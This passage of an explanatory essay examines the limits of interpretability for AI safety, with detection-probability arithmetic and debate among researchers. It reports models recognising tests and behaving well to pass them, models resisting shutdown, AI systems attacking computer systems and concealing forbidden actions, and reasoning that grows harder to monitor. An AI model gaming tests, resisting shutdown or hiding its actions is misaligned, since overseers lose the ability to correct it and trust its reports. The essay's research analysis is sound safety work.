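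The lag therefore fell from years to months mostly because of less waiting, ready-made tools, and larger teams with early access. The table gives little evidence that explaining a given amount of a network has become faster, although automation like that of Patel and colleagues may change this.

### Studies and successors

A study is most useful while people still use the model. The next table compares the time from each model's release to its study with the time from its release to a clear successor from the same developer. For InceptionV1, the study date is the publication date of *Zoom In*.

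| Model | Successor | Time to successor | Time to study |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | InceptionV3, December 2015 | 1.2 years | 5.5 years |
| GPT-2 small | GPT-3, May 2020 | 1.3 years | 3.7 years |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 3.5 months | 2.6 months |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude Haiku 4.5, October 2025 | 12 months | 5 months |

Explanations of the first two networks appeared years after their successors. The two Claude models were explained before their successors came out, though only 30 days before for Claude 3 Sonnet. The audit of Qwen3-32B fits the older pattern, because Qwen3.6 was available by the time Goodfire published the companion paper.

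Researchers can now publish partial results while a model is still current, at least when they work for its developer. To explain a model fully in that time, they would have to work far faster than they have so far. No one has fully explained even GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, and the time since its release is about six times the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

New models can also give researchers more to explain for reasons other than size. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers can at least compare written steps with a model's answer, but they have to recover unwritten steps from the network's activity. The methods for doing this gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts on a much older model.

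## What a partial explanation can and cannot assure

Understanding the ten curve detectors is enough to show that InceptionV1 detects curves, whatever its other neurons do. But it doesn't rule out a detector for a particular person's face, which could be any of the thousands of neurons that nobody has examined, or a combination of several.

To prove that a network contains some mechanism, researchers only have to understand the part that contains it, but to prove that the mechanism is absent, they have to check everywhere it could be, with a method that would recognize it there. Most safety guarantees are claims of absence, such as the claim that a model has no tendency to deceive its users. In a July 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, Wiblin pointed out that even if researchers understood 90% of a model, the deception could be in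 the other 10%, or in the last 1%.

The circuits project's claims about what it found in InceptionV1 have held up better than its claims about what was absent. The team was right that the ten neurons detect curves, but wrong that they cover every orientation. Olah and colleagues also concluded that cat faces and car fronts share nothing that could explain why one neuron responds to both. According to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks this neuron responds to a V shape found in both. If he is right, the team missed the connection even though it had examined the neuron closely.

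Attempts to make language models forget dangerous knowledge run into the same problem. A developer who trains a model to forget how to attack computer systems may wrongly conclude that the knowledge is gone because the model answers questions on the subject incorrectly. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of models trained to forget with those of the originals. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

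Nanda explained to Wiblin how this can happen by comparing a model's factual memory to a database. One can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by deleting the record for Paris or by adding ten records for Rome that outweigh it. Both changes produce the same answer to a simple question, but with the added records, a remark about loving the Eiffel Tower can lead the model to say that Barack Obama was born in Rome.

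### Reviewing part of a network

Suppose a fault sits in a single part of a network. Reviewers examine a randomly chosen share c of the parts, and if they examine the faulty part, they recognize the fault with probability d. Then

chance of finding the fault = c × d.

If c is 30%, Olah's 2020 estimate of the share of InceptionV1's neurons that the team understood, and d is a hypothetical 80%, the chance is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%.

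A clean review is therefore weak evidence. If the probability of a fault was p before the review, then after a review that finds nothing it is

p(1 − cd) ÷ (1 − pcd).

If the probability of a fault starts at p = 10%, a clean review of 30% of the parts lowers it to 7.8%, and a clean review of 90% lowers it to 3.0%. A clean review of every part still leaves 2.2%, because reviewers miss one fault in five in the parts they examine.

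If the fault is spread over ten parts and any one of them can reveal it, the chance of finding it rises to 1 − (1 − cd)¹⁰. But if each part looks harmless on its own, so that reviewers must examine all ten to have an 80% chance of recognizing the fault, the chance of finding it falls to c¹⁰ × d.

| Location of the fault | Reviewers examine 30% | Reviewers examine 90% |
|---|---|---|
| one part | 24% | 72% |
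| ten parts, any of which can reveal it | 94% | over 99.9% |
| ten parts, recognizable only together | 0.0005% | 28% |

A general habit of flattering users might leave traces in many places and be fairly easy to find. A harmful plan that a model assembles from ordinary skills would be much harder to find, since every neuron involved could be accurately described as doing something harmless. Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B could therefore offer only limited assurance of safety, even if its figures are right, because a complete catalogue of neurons can miss a fault in how they combine.

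The formulas also assume that reviewers pick parts at random. The circuits team understood about 80% of early vision but perhaps only 24% of the later layers. The chance of finding a fault in those later layers would be 19%.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center gave a far lower figure in response to Cammarata's essay, putting the share of leading models' internals that anyone understands at under 0.01%. At that coverage, someone reviewing at random would find a fault confined to one part less than once in 12,500 attempts. Hilton is presumably counting explained computations, whereas Cammarata counted neurons that somebody could describe.

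### Olah's ladder of outcomes

In his 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah described three levels of success, each a fallback for the one above:

1. Researchers understand everything inside a very powerful AI system and can be confident that nothing in it is unsafe. In an even better version, which he called microscope AI, people also become smarter by learning from what the model knows.
2. Researchers understand one slice of the model, such as its social reasoning, well enough to tell whether it is being manipulative right now.
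3. Researchers catch problems with some probability, without claiming to catch all of them, even within one class.

Fully understanding a model would support claims that something is absent from it. Understanding only the part involved in manipulation seems to support the narrower claim that the model does not manipulate, but only if no manipulation takes place outside that part, which is itself a claim of absence. In GPT-2 small, for example, backup heads can take over when researchers disable the heads they have identified as performing a task.

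To catch problems with some probability, a review only has to show that particular faults exist. Olah compared this to a mulligan, a golfer's second try after a bad shot. Suppose each attempt to train a model has a 50% chance of producing a serious fault, and the developer starts again whenever a review finds one. If reviews catch 24% of faults, 43% of the models that pass will still be faulty. If they catch 80%, the figure drops to 17%. This assumes that the developer does start again. A developer who keeps adjusting the same model until it passes may be training it to hide the fault.

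Olah also hoped that catching some problems would show society how common they are. If reviewers find faults in 3 of 20 models and catch a quarter of all faults, then about 12 of the 20 probably have one. But this estimate requires knowing the detection rate.

Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an example of the lowest level. Smith, Nanda and their colleagues recount that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Lindsey's team subtracted a direction that represents awareness of being tested, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. They could do this without explaining the rest of the model. But the subtraction only partly solved the problem, so the 8% is not a reliable estimate of how the model behaves outside tests.

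Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a broader way to look for such unspoken beliefs. They trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to rebuild the activity from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers corroborated these findings with other methods.

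### A brain scan for models

Amodei hopes for something close to Olah's lowest level, but with a high detection rate. He describes a "brain scan" that would probably reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users get around a model's safeguards. Developers would scan a model, train it to fix what they found, and scan it again, as a doctor uses MRI scans before and after treatment. In April 2025 he bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, and he gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting "most model problems" by 2027.

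A scan for faults in a model may not need to cover most of the model's concepts. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so the 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet would be about 3% of the total at most. Yet in an experiment at his company, Anthropic, a "red team" deliberately gave a model a fault and several "blue teams" found it, some of them using interpretability tools. The blue teams could also study the model's behavior, so they didn't have to inspect its parts at random, but this makes it hard to say how much interpretability contributed to their success.

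Amodei describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence, because he thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. For him, the lag between release and understanding makes sense to measure as long as understanding means a working scan. The lag should ideally be zero or negative, since a scan that arrives five months after a model's release, as the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku did, can't inform the decision to release it. He wants more researchers in the field. He also wants export controls on chips to secure a lead of one or two years, and democracies could use part of that time to work on interpretability.

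Blind trials with planted faults, repeated on each new generation of models, would be a good test of his forecast. If the detection rate rises as models become more capable, interpretability is catching up. If it falls, an extra year or two probably won't be enough. Even a high rate would leave some doubt, because naturally occurring faults may be harder to find than the ones people think to plant.

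### Edge cases

Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott doubt that the approach can work at all. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they compare AI models to the weather and the brain, complex systems whose behaviour comes from countless weak interactions. Meteorologists don't predict storms by following every molecule. Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that a model whose weights take up terabytes is unlikely to be explainable in about a paragraph. If it were, someone could probably build a far smaller model to do the same job. Any explanation short enough to grasp will therefore leave out edge cases, where the risks often are.

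An explanation that fits the inputs researchers studied may not hold for others. In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, researchers spent months finding components involved in one task, but those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. In a 2021 study of BERT, an earlier language model, the sentences that most activated a neuron followed a compelling pattern, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers used another dataset.

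The argument about length is less convincing than the one about edge cases. A very long explanation can still be useful, because people can read and check it piece by piece. But explanations of networks tend to leave out unusual cases. The handmade curve detectors, for example, lacked much of the originals' tolerance for colour and texture.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a top-down approach such as representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress them. Researchers don't have to explain every part of the model this way, but it is still hard to show that a trait is absent. Suppressing one pattern associated with dishonesty doesn't show that the model has no others.

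Potts (2025) answers this kind of pessimism in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* by noting that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. They should therefore be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on understanding. But Potts conceded in August 2025 that interpretability still had no success story in safety. When GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find or fix it. Potts thought that anyone responsible for judging a model's risk should rely for now on massive adversarial testing of behaviour. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit, published the following month, is arguably the missing success story, since the behavioural tests alone had given a rate of 0%.

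If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, the lag before a full bottom-up explanation never ends, and measuring it is pointless because safety work doesn't depend on such an explanation. The strongest evidence against them would be an explanation built from circuits that predicts what a large model does with strange inputs better than top-down methods do. The early comparisons favour Hendrycks and Hiscott, who cite DeepMind's finding that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

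### Partial tools

Nanda once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. By July 2025 he thought this was probably unachievable, because models are too complex and messy and companies will deploy very powerful ones before researchers can understand them. He now sees a high chance that interpretability will be a "medium big deal". He also thinks no other method will prove a model safe, so developers should combine several imperfect safeguards with different weaknesses.

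If three safeguards each miss 20% of problems and their misses are independent, only 0.8% of problems get past all three (0.2³). If they all miss the same problems, 20% get past. A model that recognizes tests could fool several kinds of behavioural testing at once, which is a good reason to include a safeguard that examines the model's internals.

Nanda recommends starting with the simplest tool, which is often reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In one experiment, models had resisted being shut down, apparently to preserve themselves. Nanda's colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan read their reasoning and found that they were trying to finish a set of maths problems. When he told them that allowing the shutdown was more important, they stopped resisting.

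Monitoring a model's written reasoning is becoming a weaker safeguard. Lindsey notes that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey cites this trend as one reason the Anthropic team turned to research with quicker results, since more of a model's thinking may now happen where only internal tools can detect it.

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier, after disappointing progress by its own researchers and others. They wrote that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that now matters, such as that of agents that reason at length in complex environments. They still can't rule out that complete reverse-engineering would succeed with more time. A commenter on their announcement objected that nobody could have predicted how Newton's or Darwin's work would change the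 world, and that demanding practical benefits steers people away from such discoveries.

The DeepMind researchers spent much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders reconstruct a model's activity more accurately, without knowing how much accuracy any practical use required. They learned more by testing the prediction that a classifier built on a few interpretable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, which it mostly did not. They now measure progress by proxy tasks, such as finding a hidden goal that someone has trained into a model.

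For this kind of research, how old a model is when it is explained matters less than whether the explanation helps with a task that simpler methods can't do. Cammarata's essay could change that if other groups confirm it, because full reverse-engineering would then seem much more achievable. Potts considers the essay little more than a hunch. Neurons have had mixed results on practical tests so far. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but that they help auditors find hidden behaviours in modified models.

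Much of the work that Lindsey describes begins after something has gone wrong. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time. They need to show that a particular cause exists, and they know which moments to examine, so they can manage with a very incomplete understanding of the model. The important delay is between the incident and its explanation, however old the model is. To check an explanation, investigators can remove the supposed cause and see whether the behaviour stops. If the behaviour kept returning after such repairs, that would be a strong argument for going back to the slower attempt to understand the whole model.
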